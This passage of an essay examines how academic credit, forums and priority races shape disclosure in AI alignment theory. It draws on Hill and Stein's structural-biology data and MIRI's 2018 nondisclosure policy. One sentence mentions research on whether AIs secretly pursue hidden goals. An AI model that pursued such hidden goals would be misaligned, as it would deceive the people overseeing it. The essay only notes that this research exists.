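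Some commenters on Krueger's post gave first-hand accounts that bear on disclosure. One had shown forum articles to people who work in machine learning. Some of them assumed there was a good reason they had never heard of the author. Others could not connect the article to mathematics or code well enough to say even that it was wrong. Another commenter, who works in machine learning, often found research on LessWrong harder to understand than academic papers, despite being frustrated by papers written to impress reviewers. If these readers are typical, some results on the forum are public without being disclosed in the economists' sense.

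The most specific complaints about reinvention concern experimental work. Transformer reports that specialists in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. They say the newcomers don't engage meaningfully with mainstream academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Theorists may do the same, but this example doesn't show that they do.

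A better example from theory is functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed at MIRI. It holds that an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is used, including in other people's predictions of the agent. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* observes that many people in the community around LessWrong take the theory very seriously, but that academic decision theorists do not, and that academics have said little about it publicly.

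The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal and recommended another round of major revisions. The editors rejected it because it still had serious problems after one round. Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he does not normally publish his referee reports. He made an exception because the authors were well known outside academia, and he wanted to explain why philosophers were slow to take up the theory and why he thought it was wrong.

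Supporters of academic publishing can fairly say that the journal got an expert to read the paper closely and object in detail. But Yudkowsky and Soares had seen reason to seek academic credit, and had revised their paper to get it. If Schwarz had followed his usual practice, readers outside the journal would not have seen his objections.

Krueger thinks weak arguments also damage the field's reputation. Transformer quotes his view that LessWrong has endorsed unsubstantiated claims, such as that AIs will be "rational agents", and so some established researchers see its members as far too confident beginners. Krueger believes careful formal work could fix many of these arguments by making their unstated assumptions explicit. According to the economic theory, people will neglect this kind of slow, technical work when credit is weak.

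Another of Transformer's criticisms fits the theory less well. The article says that AI safety research gathers in a few small clusters instead of diversifying, whereas weak credit should lead to more varied projects. It attributes much of this to the closeness of funders and researchers, who often live and work in the same few places. If most of the money comes from a few people with similar views, researchers may crowd into the same approach to please them, much as academics do to win a prize.

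Academic credit also doesn't reliably prevent groupthink. Transformer cites researchers who compare recent work on whether AIs secretly pursue their own goals with the study of ape language 50 years ago, when scientists read too much into what their animals did. The ape researchers had university posts and published in academic journals.

Alignment researchers may also have stayed away from academia partly because it had little credit to offer them. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote the subject off as "very fringe". By 2025 it was a very popular topic among computer science students. Manheim, reviewing Krueger's post about two years after it appeared, saw "significant movement" towards clearer writing and academic publication. He gave no figures, but this movement is what we would expect if Krueger is right and academic credit had become easier to get.

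## The case that forums and a shared goal replace journals

Krueger and Manheim think alignment researchers publish too few papers, but the people who built the Alignment Forum thought a forum was more promising than a conference or journal. When it opened in 2018, they wrote that they might have invested in a conference or journal two decades earlier, but that with the internet a forum could offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" (quoted in the EA Forum's entry on the site). They also wanted researchers from many organisations, with very different approaches, to talk to each other. Until then, these researchers had posted their work on company blogs, personal sites and forums such as LessWrong.

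On a forum, later readers can see both an objection and the author's answer, whereas referees usually report in private. The founders also welcomed any thought a researcher might mention to a lab colleague, so authors can get criticism while an idea is still easy to change, before they consider it finished and send it to a referee.

Speed matters a great deal in experimental work. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Speed matters less in theory, because a theorem doesn't go out of date when a new model is released. But a theorist building on an earlier result still wants to know quickly whether it is wrong.

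The forum attracted discussion. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, several hundred researchers contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments in its first nearly three years. That is between four and five comments per post on average, though a comment can be anything from a word of thanks to a detailed refutation.

### The cost of a conference paper

Steven Byrnes made the fullest case against Krueger's advice in the comments on Krueger's post. Byrnes trained as a physicist and studies how to make AI safe if it turns out to learn the way the human brain does. By then he had worked on alignment full-time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper on it. He had no immediate plans to write one and said the decision was not even close.

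He divided a researcher's time between working things out, explaining them to others who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and explaining them to machine-learning researchers in general. He agreed that the last deserves some effort, but suspected that the field already does slightly too much of it. University researchers like Krueger do it all the time, so he expected good ideas from the forum to reach other academics through them. He compared alignment researchers to climate modellers, who he thought should spend most of their time building better models and discussing them with each other in their own jargon.

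Byrnes thought that for some people, getting results into a conference would at least halve the time they had left for everything else. If a theorist can either post four results a year or publish two as papers, the papers are better for the field only if each is worth more than twice as much as a post. The theorist may also choose different problems to satisfy reviewers. One researcher, commenting on a proposal for an alignment journal, agreed that work like logical induction is very hard to publish and that people feel pressure to write something more conventional, but thought this an acceptable tradeoff for a place in a prestigious field.

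Manheim had argued that authors write up too little because most of the benefit goes to others. Byrnes replied that authors also have a reason to care too much about their publication records, since grants, jobs and status go to people with visible signs of progress, whether or not they have made any. Academics themselves complain that colleagues exaggerate how original their results are, follow fashions and split one result into several papers. Trueblood and colleagues (2025) similarly write in *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform* that for many researchers the original purpose of journals, spreading research, has become entangled with an "academic prestige economy". If these criticisms are right, Krueger's proposal to make grants depend on legible outputs would add to a pressure that is already too strong.

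Byrnes was still trying to reach academics. He wrote posts for neuroscientists that assumed no knowledge of AI safety, emailed the people whose work he discussed for comments before publishing, and gave a one-hour talk to anyone who invited him. He was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas in detail than if he had spent the same time on peer-reviewed papers, though this was his own impression and he couldn't observe how many readers those papers would have had. Sometimes, when he had read a paper closely and talked to its author, the author told him he might be the first to do so apart from collaborators and referees.

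Byrnes later moved somewhat towards academic publishing. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2024, he said he would probably rework some of his posts into a paper for a neuroscience journal. The next year's review, *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025), mentions several people who wanted to cite his introductory series of 15 posts but could not or would not put forum posts in a bibliography, so he put the series on a preprint server as a 200-page PDF. A helper did all the hard work of converting it, and no referee reviewed it. For these readers, the obstacle was the format and location of the work rather than the lack of peer review.

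### Subjects chosen for their lack of prestige

Another commenter on the journal proposal questioned whether academic prestige is any guide to alignment research. The commenter argued that researchers and funders who worry about an AI catastrophe often look for subjects that are important for preventing one but lack the prestige to attract enough academics, and that they typically move elsewhere if a subject becomes respectable. The commenter saw no easy way for a journal to give prestige to work that people had chosen partly because it had none.

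The reasoning about subjects is sound. If two subjects matter equally and a thousand academics already work on one of them, one more person will usually contribute more by working on the other. A hiring committee that went by prestige would prefer the candidate from the crowded subject.

But the argument has much less bearing on individual results. Academic neglect of agent foundations doesn't show whether a particular proof about agents is correct or new. A referee who knows the mathematics could judge both, even if the subject is unfashionable. An author who chose the subject for its importance has as much reason as anyone to want that judgement.

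AI safety has also become far more popular. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. By the commenter's reasoning, the researchers who most want to prevent a catastrophe should now be leaving the popular parts of the field. The new prestige may not extend to theory. A forum user recalled Oliver Habryka, one of the Alignment Forum's developers, saying there were two ways to make AI safety prestigious. One was to win respect for serious work on the alignment problem. The other, which is often easier, was to redefine the field to include more obviously respectable problems, such as those with self-driving cars.

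### When researchers want what the funder wants

The economic argument for credit assumes that researchers and funders want different things. A funder that can't see how hard a theorist works has less to worry about if the theorist also wants the problem solved. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) studied organisations such as nonprofits and public bureaucracies, whose staff often believe in the mission. They found that organisations have less need for "high-powered incentives", meaning rewards that depend strongly on results, when their workers share their mission. The priority rule is one such incentive.

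In the invented example, where the write-up cost 30 and the result was worth 500 to society, an author who gives the social benefit a weight of *w* will publish if credit is worth at least 30 − 500*w*. At a weight of 6%, the author needs no credit.

A shared goal could even do better than competition for credit. Two mathematicians who only want a theorem proved have no reason to hide their lemmas from each other. In the earlier example of two teams, a team that didn't care who succeeded would have left the popular approach, because leaving made it more likely that at least one team would succeed.

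All this requires researchers and funders to agree on both the goal and what would help achieve it. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that practically everyone working towards safe AI, himself included, thinks many of the others have projects that would make things worse if they succeeded. A funder and a theorist who disagree this much have different aims in practice, even though both want AI to be safe. A funder can avoid this problem by supporting only people who share its views, but Besley and Ghatak warn that such matching can entrench conservatism and resistance to innovation.

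Researchers who do agree may all choose the same approach. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that this happens when each scientist chooses the theory the evidence favours. According to *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"*, he thought that scientists who wanted credit would spread out more because they would see an advantage in neglected approaches. Dasgupta and Maskin had found that rivals for a prize choose projects that are too similar, so the effect of credit on variety seems to depend on the model. Bright, in *On Fraud*, reports that philosophers have largely found selfish credit-seeking good for science as a whole, while *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science* (2016) reached mixed conclusions. Theorists who want the problem solved, whoever solves it, would avoid crowding only if they also considered what everyone else was doing.

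Funders also can't observe motives. When alignment theory paid badly, people who took it up were probably sincere, but funders can less safely assume this as salaries rise. Even sincere researchers may keep a result secret if they think it would help someone build dangerous AI. A review of AI safety charities pointed out that funders then can't tell valuable secret research from idleness.

### The work that a shared goal leaves undone

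If the result in the invented example were worth only 100 to society, the author with a weight of 6% would need credit worth 24 to publish it. A shared goal is therefore a weaker reason to do work whose benefit is small or hard to see. Explaining an old result more clearly, checking someone else's proof and reporting a failed approach are often work of this kind, even when together they help the field a great deal.

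Checking can go undone even when everyone wants it done. Suppose every reader of a proof values having it checked at 10, and checking it costs 3. A single reader would do it. If there are several, each would rather leave it to somebody else, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. If the readers are alike and can't coordinate, each will check with some probability. For checking and not checking to be equally attractive, there must be a 30% chance that none of the others will check. With *n* readers, the chance that nobody checks is then

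0.3^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

A larger audience makes it more likely that nobody checks, even though all the readers want the same thing. The chance is 9% with two readers, 26% with ten and almost 30% with a hundred.

A journal editor can ask a particular person to check a paper. Forum readers can step in when they see that nobody has responded to a post, but they may notice too late. One alignment researcher said they often avoid the forum for months to limit distraction, and then have little motivation to comment on a post that is two months old. *An alignment journal*, a 2026 description of the field's new journal, adds that experts generally get no reward for reviewing forum posts, because universities regard this as informal. Journals don't pay referees either, and editors can't make them read carefully. Transformer reports that overworked computer scientists increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT.

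Clear explanations of alignment theory also seem to be scarce. In a 2026 comment on one of Byrnes's posts, a newcomer to alignment said that people in other parts of the field mostly asked what agent foundations was when it came up. The newcomer wanted theorists to explain more clearly what they were doing, what they agreed on and why they rejected other approaches. An agent foundations researcher replied that explaining such ideas was the hardest part, and that people often make most of their progress while trying to explain them. If so, Byrnes's division of time into research and communication overstates how much time writing takes away from research, because some of the research happens during the writing.

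Forums make it easy to report a failure. In his review of 2025, Byrnes said he had tried to write about a world with many competing AIs, ended up with a pile of notes and "much lingering confusion", and given up for the time being. Few journals would publish that. He linked to a comment containing one of his ideas, and other researchers now know that he got stuck, but they would need his notes to avoid the same dead ends.

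### Researchers who are less active or less established

One reply to Byrnes accepted his account of himself, calling him "very unusually proactive" and saying the typical member of the community would be far better off doing the same. But reaching academics without papers is in many ways harder than publishing papers. Byrnes also had a PhD, and an early-career researcher with neither a PhD nor papers will find it hard to be taken seriously.

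Without published papers, newcomers to the field depend more on whom they know to get hired. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew, because he had to vet strangers. A stranger with a published paper has already passed at least one check by somebody else.

Requiring beginners to publish papers has drawbacks too. Yeung's *Forcing PhD students to publish is bad for science* starts from the idea that losing all published papers would hurt science less than losing what living scientists know. He thinks real knowledge and judgement are in scientists' minds, and that the literature is only an incomplete record of how they got there. A student who hurries to produce papers may learn less of what matters. But so few people work on alignment theory that when one leaves, the field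 can lose much of what it knows about a subject, so even an incomplete record is valuable.

A good record may get a theorist hired without persuading outsiders that the field is right. *Tales of rebellion against externally opaque meritocracies* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that outsiders can't tell a group of real experts from a clique that has talked itself into something, unless the group produces results that anyone can verify. Success in a neighbouring field helps little. String theorists proposed deep mathematical conjectures that mathematicians later proved, and critics answered that this was good mathematics but bad physics. Alignment theorists could face the same criticism, since review at a mathematics journal can confirm that a theorem about agents is true without showing that it would make any AI safer.

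## The case that racing for credit would do harm

Krueger and Byrnes disagree about whether academic credit is worth the time it takes to earn. Another objection is that competing for credit would make the research worse, because researchers who fear being scooped publish before their work is ready. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, quote Charles Darwin's complaint that naming species after their first discoverers put "a premium on hasty and careless work". If Darwin was right, alignment theorists with little credit to win can take their time, and a prestigious journal might remove that advantage.

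Some alignment theorists have another reason to distrust any system that rewards fast publication. A result about aligning AI might also help somebody build dangerous AI.

### Why scientists rush their most promising projects

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein model two scientists who have the same idea for a project. Each first decides how much to invest in trying to start it, and the attempt may fail. A scientist who succeeds then decides how long to work before publishing. The finished work is worth *P* × *Q*(*m*), where *P* is the project's potential and *Q*(*m*) is the share of that potential the scientist achieves by working for a time *m*. More time always improves the work, but by less and less. Whoever publishes first gets more credit, but the runner-up gets some. Neither scientist can see whether the other has started.

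A scientist who is sure of having no rival should publish once the work is improving no faster than the discount rate *r*, the rate at which a result loses value by arriving later:

*Q*′(*m*)/*Q*(*m*) = *r*.

With a possible rival, every extra month also increases the risk of coming second. Suppose the rival has started with probability *g*, and may have begun up to a time *D* earlier or later. If first place earns a share *a* of the work's value as credit and second place a share *b*, both scientists will publish when

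*Q*′(*m*)/*Q*(*m*) = *r* + *g*(*a* − *b*) / (*D*[2*a* − *g*(*a* − *b*)]).

The extra term is positive, so they stop sooner, while the work is still improving quickly. In an appendix, Hill and Stein show that the rest of society would want them to follow the first rule, because nobody else cares which of them finishes first.

The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate how large the effect can be. It assumes that the work reaches 63% of its potential after one year and 86% after two, that the discount rate is 10% a year, and that the rival may have started up to a year earlier or later.

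| Chance of a rival | Credit for second place, relative to first | Time spent | Share of potential achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29 months | 91% |
| 50% | One fifth | 16 months | 74% |
| 90% | One fifth | 11 months | 60% |
| 90% | One half | 15 months | 72% |

The project's potential matters because it attracts rivals, though it does not appear in either rule. When everyone can see that a project would make its author well known, more people invest in starting it, and each has to assume that someone else is close behind. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their most rushed work on the most important questions.

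The last two rows of the table differ only in the credit for second place. Raising that credit recovers much of the lost quality without reducing the winner's share. Some journals have tried this. *Race to the bottom*, Hill and Stein's summary for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, quotes a 2017 promise by the biology journal *eLife* not to penalise a manuscript because a similar paper had come out a few weeks or months earlier.

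### The test on protein structures

Hill and Stein tested the model in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They usually grow crystals of a protein, expose them to X-rays and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Most journals require authors to deposit the structure in the public Protein Data Bank. The databank calculates or checks several scores for how detailed the data are and how well the model fits, so authors can't inflate them. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores into an index of quality, which measures how well a team did the work regardless of how important the protein is.

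They estimated a project's potential by predicting how often other papers would cite the structure in its first three years. The prediction used only what scientists could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of papers already written about it. It explained only about 18% of the variation. They counted a project as a race if a second team had deposited the same structure by the time the first team's became public.

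The main sample had 16,215 structures from universities and companies, deposited up to 2018. Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were over 60% more likely to be in a race, from a base of about 6%. Teams took about two and a half months less to go from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure, an 11% reduction. The resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

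The difficulty of working with important proteins seems to explain little of the gap in quality. When Hill and Stein controlled for the size of the structure, which strongly predicts quality, their estimate shrank by only a tenth. The gap also appeared within the work of individual laboratory heads, so it doesn't come only from careless people choosing glamorous projects.

In another check, Hill and Stein compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins attract more competing researchers because they matter more to medicine, but they are no more complex. They were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race, and Hill and Stein estimate that the extra competition shortened the work by about two months and lowered its quality by 0.2 standard deviations.

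### Scientists who care less about being first

Structural genomics groups are the most useful comparison for alignment theory. Unlike university laboratories, their mission is to solve structures for as wide a variety of proteins as possible, which public funders pay them to do because it makes later structures easier to solve. Only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's, but all the structures in the study are in the databank, where anyone can use them. Judging these groups by their journal papers would therefore miss about four fifths of the structures they disclosed.

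On the least promising proteins, the two kinds of team did work of about the same quality. As potential rose, quality fell for both, but it fell faster for the teams competing for credit. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which they estimate lowers the quality of high-potential structures by 0.4 standard deviations and shortens the work by more than four months. They consider this estimate conservative because structural genomics scientists may also care somewhat about being first, in which case competition also caused part of the fall in the quality of their work.

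The structural genomics groups also deposited their structures more than a year sooner on average, at least partly because they often wrote no paper. Their proteins were simpler and less studied, which probably helped. Still, this is good evidence that scientists can share results quickly and work carefully without much credit for being first.

It is weaker evidence that alignment theorists will do the same. A funder of structural genomics can count the deposits and look up a quality score for each, so monitoring is much easier. Alignment theory has no such databank, and a forum has no score for whether a proof is sound. Hill and Stein themselves find it hard to imagine an objective ranking of mathematics papers by quality, as distinct from importance.

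### What scientists say they would do, and what it costs

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that asked 309 structural biologists about imaginary projects. Some read that their project would probably appear in a leading journal, and others read that it would appear in a middling one. The first group put the chance of a rival at 72% on average, and the second at 57%. Hill and Stein then told some scientists that a rival was very likely and others that one was very unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months instead of 17.

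The effect on care was smaller. Scientists who expected a rival scored 3.4% lower on a list of checks they would do before submitting the paper, such as proofreading and reviewing the literature. Their scores were 5% to 10% lower for the more substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiment.

The same experiment with 8,237 researchers across ten fields gave similar results in most of the fields. These included ecology, optics and social psychology, but not mathematics or computer science. Fewer than one in ten of the people contacted completed the survey, and what they said they would do may differ from what they do.

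Low initial quality matters less if somebody soon improves the work. Later deposits of the same proteins closed about three quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required new crystals and new data. Assuming $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. Other assumptions about the cost per structure widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The upper figures count every repeated structure, even those no better than the original, so the lower ones are probably a better guide.

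Completing rushed work does not always require so much repetition. Hill and Stein give the example of the ornithologist Charles Sibley, who published a survey of proteins from more than 700 bird species in 1960. If fear of a rival had made him publish a year earlier with half as many species, somebody else could have added the rest without repeating his work.

A theorem is in some ways more like the bird survey than like a protein structure. If an author rushes out a correct proof of a weak result, the next author can start from that proof and strengthen it with little extra work. Haste would do more damage if it led to an error. If the third lemma of a long proof is false, everything after it may be useless, and readers may spend months building on the result before anyone notices.

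### Whether alignment theorists would race

Hill and Stein say their results would apply only to fields where researchers agree on which projects are most promising, lose something substantial by coming second, and do better work when they spend longer on it.

Agent foundations doesn't fit the first of these well. Researchers there disagree about which questions matter, and very few people work on any one of them. Someone developing a framework that only two other people understand has little reason to fear a rival. A race is more likely in the parts of alignment theory that overlap with established disciplines, where many people can recognise a good open problem and have the skill to work on it. Resolution's plans to hire dozens of people could also lead to more people working on the same problems.

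A forum author now loses little by coming second, because being first earns so little credit. A prestigious journal would change that, but how much depends on its rules. It could give full credit for careful work and still accept a second, independent proof that arrived a few months after the first. In Hill and Stein's model, people rush because of the priority premium and the chance of a rival. If first and second place earned the same, nobody would have a reason to hurry, however large the reward.

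The third condition probably holds for some of a theorist's work. A new idea may come in an afternoon or never, and another six months of work might not help. But checking each step, looking for counterexamples and explaining the result all improve with steady effort, and an author in a hurry can easily cut them short.

Structural biologists once had a norm that helped them avoid races. When a team announced it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left the problem to that team. This norm broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, and scientists now keep their projects secret. A field as small as agent foundations could probably sustain a similar norm, since many of its researchers already say publicly what they are working on. But a team with crystals is past the most uncertain stage of its project, while an author with an unfinished proof may not be.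 An author who reserved a problem might keep others away from it for years without solving it.

Hill and Stein do not recommend less competition in general. Competition may encourage hard work that benefits everyone, an effect they did not try to measure. Their study gives alignment theorists a reason to be careful about the size of the priority premium, but it helps less in deciding whether to seek academic credit at all.

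### Results that might be dangerous to publish

Even careful, correct work could do harm if it made AI more powerful before anyone knew how to control it. Credit for being first weakens an author's reasons to hold such work back. In the invented example, the theorist gains 70 by publishing with full credit. If the theorist weights effects on society at 2%, even a harmful result is worth publishing to the theorist unless the expected harm exceeds 3,500, seven times the benefit of the useful result. With credit of 25, the theorist loses 5 by publishing even before counting the harm, so would keep the harmful result private.

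Holding back is even harder when a rival is about to publish the same thing, because an author who stays silent gives up the credit and prevents very little harm.

MIRI took this worry further than any other alignment group. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) announced a policy that MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", under which most of its results would stay private unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described the policy as the most extreme reaction to worries about openness that the outlet had yet seen. AI researchers at the time routinely posted their papers online for free.

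Since 2017 MIRI had been looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small adjustments. It wanted a new way to build AI that would be easier to understand and align from the start. Nate Soares, who led MIRI, used two analogies to explain why such work might or might not be dangerous.

Soares thought that a successful theory of alignment might resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer keeps track of an upper and a lower bound for each number. This guarantees that rounding errors don't exceed a known size, but it makes no calculation faster. If alignment theory is similarly harmless, researchers should spread it as widely as possible. Probability theory is more worrying because, although it can't recognise a cat in a picture by itself, it was central to the discovery of the machine-learning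 methods that can. Soares thought nobody could easily tell in advance which ideas a new insight would lead to, so he favoured caution and possibly very long delays.

He also thought the danger would be smaller if deep learning, the approach based on large neural networks, was already close to producing human-level AI, because an unusual theory would then have little time to influence how people built it. Progress since then has made this more plausible. Malo, MIRI's chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that GPT-4 and its predecessor had made some colleagues think dangerous AI might need few or no further advances in algorithms. By Soares's reasoning, abstract work on agents is now less risky to publish than it seemed in 2018. This doesn't hold for theory about neural networks themselves, because companies could apply it at once.

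### Why MIRI also wanted privacy

Most of MIRI's reasons for the policy had little to do with dangerous results. Soares thought explaining half-formed ideas took time from research and helped few people. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's, who filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. Most scientists could ignore the notes and wait for the equations. Soares admitted that logical induction had no practical use for people working in machine learning, and said it was not meant to have any.

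Privacy was also supposed to help researchers think. According to Soares, many at MIRI avoided whole lines of thought because they didn't yet know whether the results would be safe to share. They reported thinking more freely and for longer at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. He added that people don't realise how much they think about outsiders' opinions of their work until they spend a long time without an audience. These are the researchers' own impressions, but they bear on academic credit too, because authors who need credit can never ignore their audience.

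Soares also complained that he knew of no AI venue where an author could report having become less confused about something. Such progress often sounds obvious once somebody has put it into words. He thought the papers he wrote for academic publication did a poor job of explaining what had originally confused him.

These are largely the reasons Dasgupta and David's theory would predict for authors with little credit to gain. Soares mentioned that he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, which concerns agents that modify themselves. He added in a footnote that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", because he was not spending much time writing papers. He did not suggest that the result was dangerous. A researcher with MIRI funding, whom the policy did not directly affect, described something similar. This researcher avoided ideas that seemed likely to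 increase risk and made nearly everything else public, as far as the effort of writing it up allowed.

A policy of secrecy can hide ordinary neglect. When results are kept private by default, nobody has to decide whether a particular result is dangerous or just tedious to write up.

### What the policy cost and what became of it

MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to find and judge new researchers, get feedback from outsiders, persuade donors and speed up other people's work. Keeping secrets would also be a social and practical burden. Soares said these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018, MIRI was less short of money and less interested in outreach. Soares also recognised that the longer MIRI held a result back, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it.

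The financial cost seems to have been bearable. MIRI opened a fundraiser four days after the announcement and raised $946,981 from 345 donors, well above its first target of $500,000 but short of its second, $1.2 million (MIRI, 2018). Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported about $6.4 million in support for the year, more than two thirds of it from Open Philanthropy. We can't know how much more MIRI would have raised if donors had been able to see its work.

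MIRI also kept recruiting. In May 2019, it reported in *2018 in review* (2019) that it had three more research staff than in late 2017 and would most likely make six to eight hires by the end of the year.

Secrecy also affected colleagues inside MIRI. One former researcher recalled being told not to ask colleagues about their work, in case answering meant revealing that a secret project existed. Staff were supposed to ask an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. A critic found this absurd, since people at MIRI presumably understood the danger. Someone else suggested that many researchers preferred to say nothing because it was easier than remembering exactly what they could share.

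In December 2020 Soares wrote that the MIRI research project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some colleagues still had hope for the theory. According to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*, MIRI began scaling back its alignment research around then and turned to communications and governance in 2023.

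Secrecy made the failure harder to learn from, though it may not have caused it, since ambitious research often fails in public too. Had the work been public, an outside mathematician might have found a flaw in the theory in 2018, or, if the theory was right but MIRI carried it out badly, another group could have tried again. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* calls the secrecy understandable, but says that in some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or why it did or didn't work.

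Much of MIRI's other work was also private by default in 2020, but MIRI did publish infra-Bayesianism, which it considered one of its most interesting public results of the year. Outsiders can therefore at least judge whether that theory deserves more work.

Some results are probably too dangerous to publish. Scientists get academic credit only for what they disclose, so credit can't reward work on these results. The money for it has to come from funders who trust the researchers without seeing the work. MIRI had such funders, partly because people already knew it for results it had published before 2018. A new group with the same worries and no public record would find it much harder to get them.

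## How much disclosure depends on credit

Krueger and Manheim expect theorists to leave results unwritten when academic credit is missing. Byrnes and the founders of the Alignment Forum expect people who care about the problem to share what they find anyway. Anyone who worries about racing would prefer less credit at stake. To judge between these views, it helps to separate the credit an author gets for publishing at all from the priority premium, the extra credit for being first. In the invented example, a selfish author publishes only if the credit exceeds the effort of writing up the result, set at 30, and the premium of 80 mostly affects how fast the author publishes.

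### What second place costs

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the premium in structural biology, using the same databank as their study of rushed work. Dasgupta and David had argued that runners-up get little credit because nobody can tell whether they copied the winner. In this databank, deposit dates can rule out copying. Scientists usually deposit a structure at about the time they submit their paper, and it stays hidden until publication, typically two to six months later. A second team that deposits a structure of the same or a very similar protein before the first team's becomes public must have finished independently.

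Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. In one, teams at Leiden and the University of California, Irvine, worked on the same pair of linked proteins. Leiden collected its data seven months earlier, but Irvine deposited its structure a week before Leiden, and the databank released it two months before Leiden's. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and had 52 citations after five years, while Leiden's appeared in a more specialised journal and had 39.

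Across all the races, winning papers averaged about 29 citations in their first five years. Scooped papers got 21% fewer, which still gave them 44% of the pair's total. They were also about a fifth less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. But being scooped reduced a team's chance of publishing by only 2.6 percentage points, from 88%.

Better teams might both win more races and attract more citations, which would exaggerate the penalty for losing. Winners did come from top universities slightly more often, but controlling for such differences barely changed the results. The measured penalty could also be too small, because misidentifying winners shrinks it. Hill and Stein decided who had won by the databank's release dates, and in the 99 races where they could compare these with journal dates, the two gave the same winner only 83% of the time.

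If second place in the invented example were worth 79 instead of 20, a month's delay with a 10% risk of being scooped would reduce the author's expected credit by about 2 instead of 8. An author who came second would still gain 49 by publishing. In structural biology, then, most of the credit comes from publishing the result at all, so even a scientist who was sure of coming second would usually have good reason to publish.

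Being scooped may cause scientists to lose more than citations to one paper. Hill and Stein also followed the scientists for five years and found that those who were scooped received 20% fewer citations to their later work. The loss was 34% for those who had been publishing for seven years or less, and these newer scientists were also 12% less likely to publish anything in the life sciences during that time. So a modest difference in credit can matter a great deal to people without an established reputation.

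Teams that learned they had lost after collecting their data but before depositing a structure took about 1.4 years longer to publish than teams that were scooped later. They used the time to add more proteins or to explain what the protein does, and were more likely to use the winner's structure to work out their own. This is encouraging, because losing led them to publish something different rather than give up. But teams that abandoned their projects before depositing anything, and whose results therefore never reached anyone, don't appear in the databank.

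### What scientists expect to lose

People decide what to publish based on what they expect to gain or lose. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project, and then that a rival had published the same result in *Science*. The table compares their average answers with data from the databank. Its last column covers the races most like the imaginary one, those in which the loser was scooped early in the publication process and at least one paper appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

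| | Scientists' estimate | All projects | Most similar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by being scooped | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |

Multiplying the risk by the loss gives the share of a paper's citations that an author should expect to lose to a possible rival. That share is about 16% based on the scientists' answers and about 1% based on the most similar projects.

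Some of this gap may come from how scientists understood the question, since they could be thinking of rivals whose papers overlap with theirs in ways that the databank can't detect. Also, only 9% of those contacted answered. Even so, Hill says in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science* (2025) that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not".

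A small premium can therefore have a large effect on behaviour if people believe it is large. Similarly, a theorist on a forum who has heard that academics take unpublished ideas without giving credit may withhold an idea, even if this rarely happens. A journal for alignment theory could also start a race to publish that its actual rewards wouldn't justify.

### Whether a field without journals has a premium

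Most of the citation penalty seems to come from which journal publishes the scooped paper. In races where both papers reached a ranked journal, the scooped paper got 16% fewer citations. When Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal, the difference fell to 4%, which is barely distinguishable from zero. By this measure, editors and referees account for nearly three quarters of the penalty, and readers for the rest.

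Editors at leading journals want new results. Scooped papers occasionally appeared in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, but 90% of them were already under review when the rival's structure came out. One publisher would give Hill and Stein its editorial dates only if it stayed anonymous, because it did not want public evidence that it published scooped papers.

If journals provide most of the premium for being first, a field that publishes on forums might offer very little. Authors there would lose almost nothing by coming second, which would explain why they take their time writing up results. But there are several reasons to doubt that the finding applies so directly to forums.

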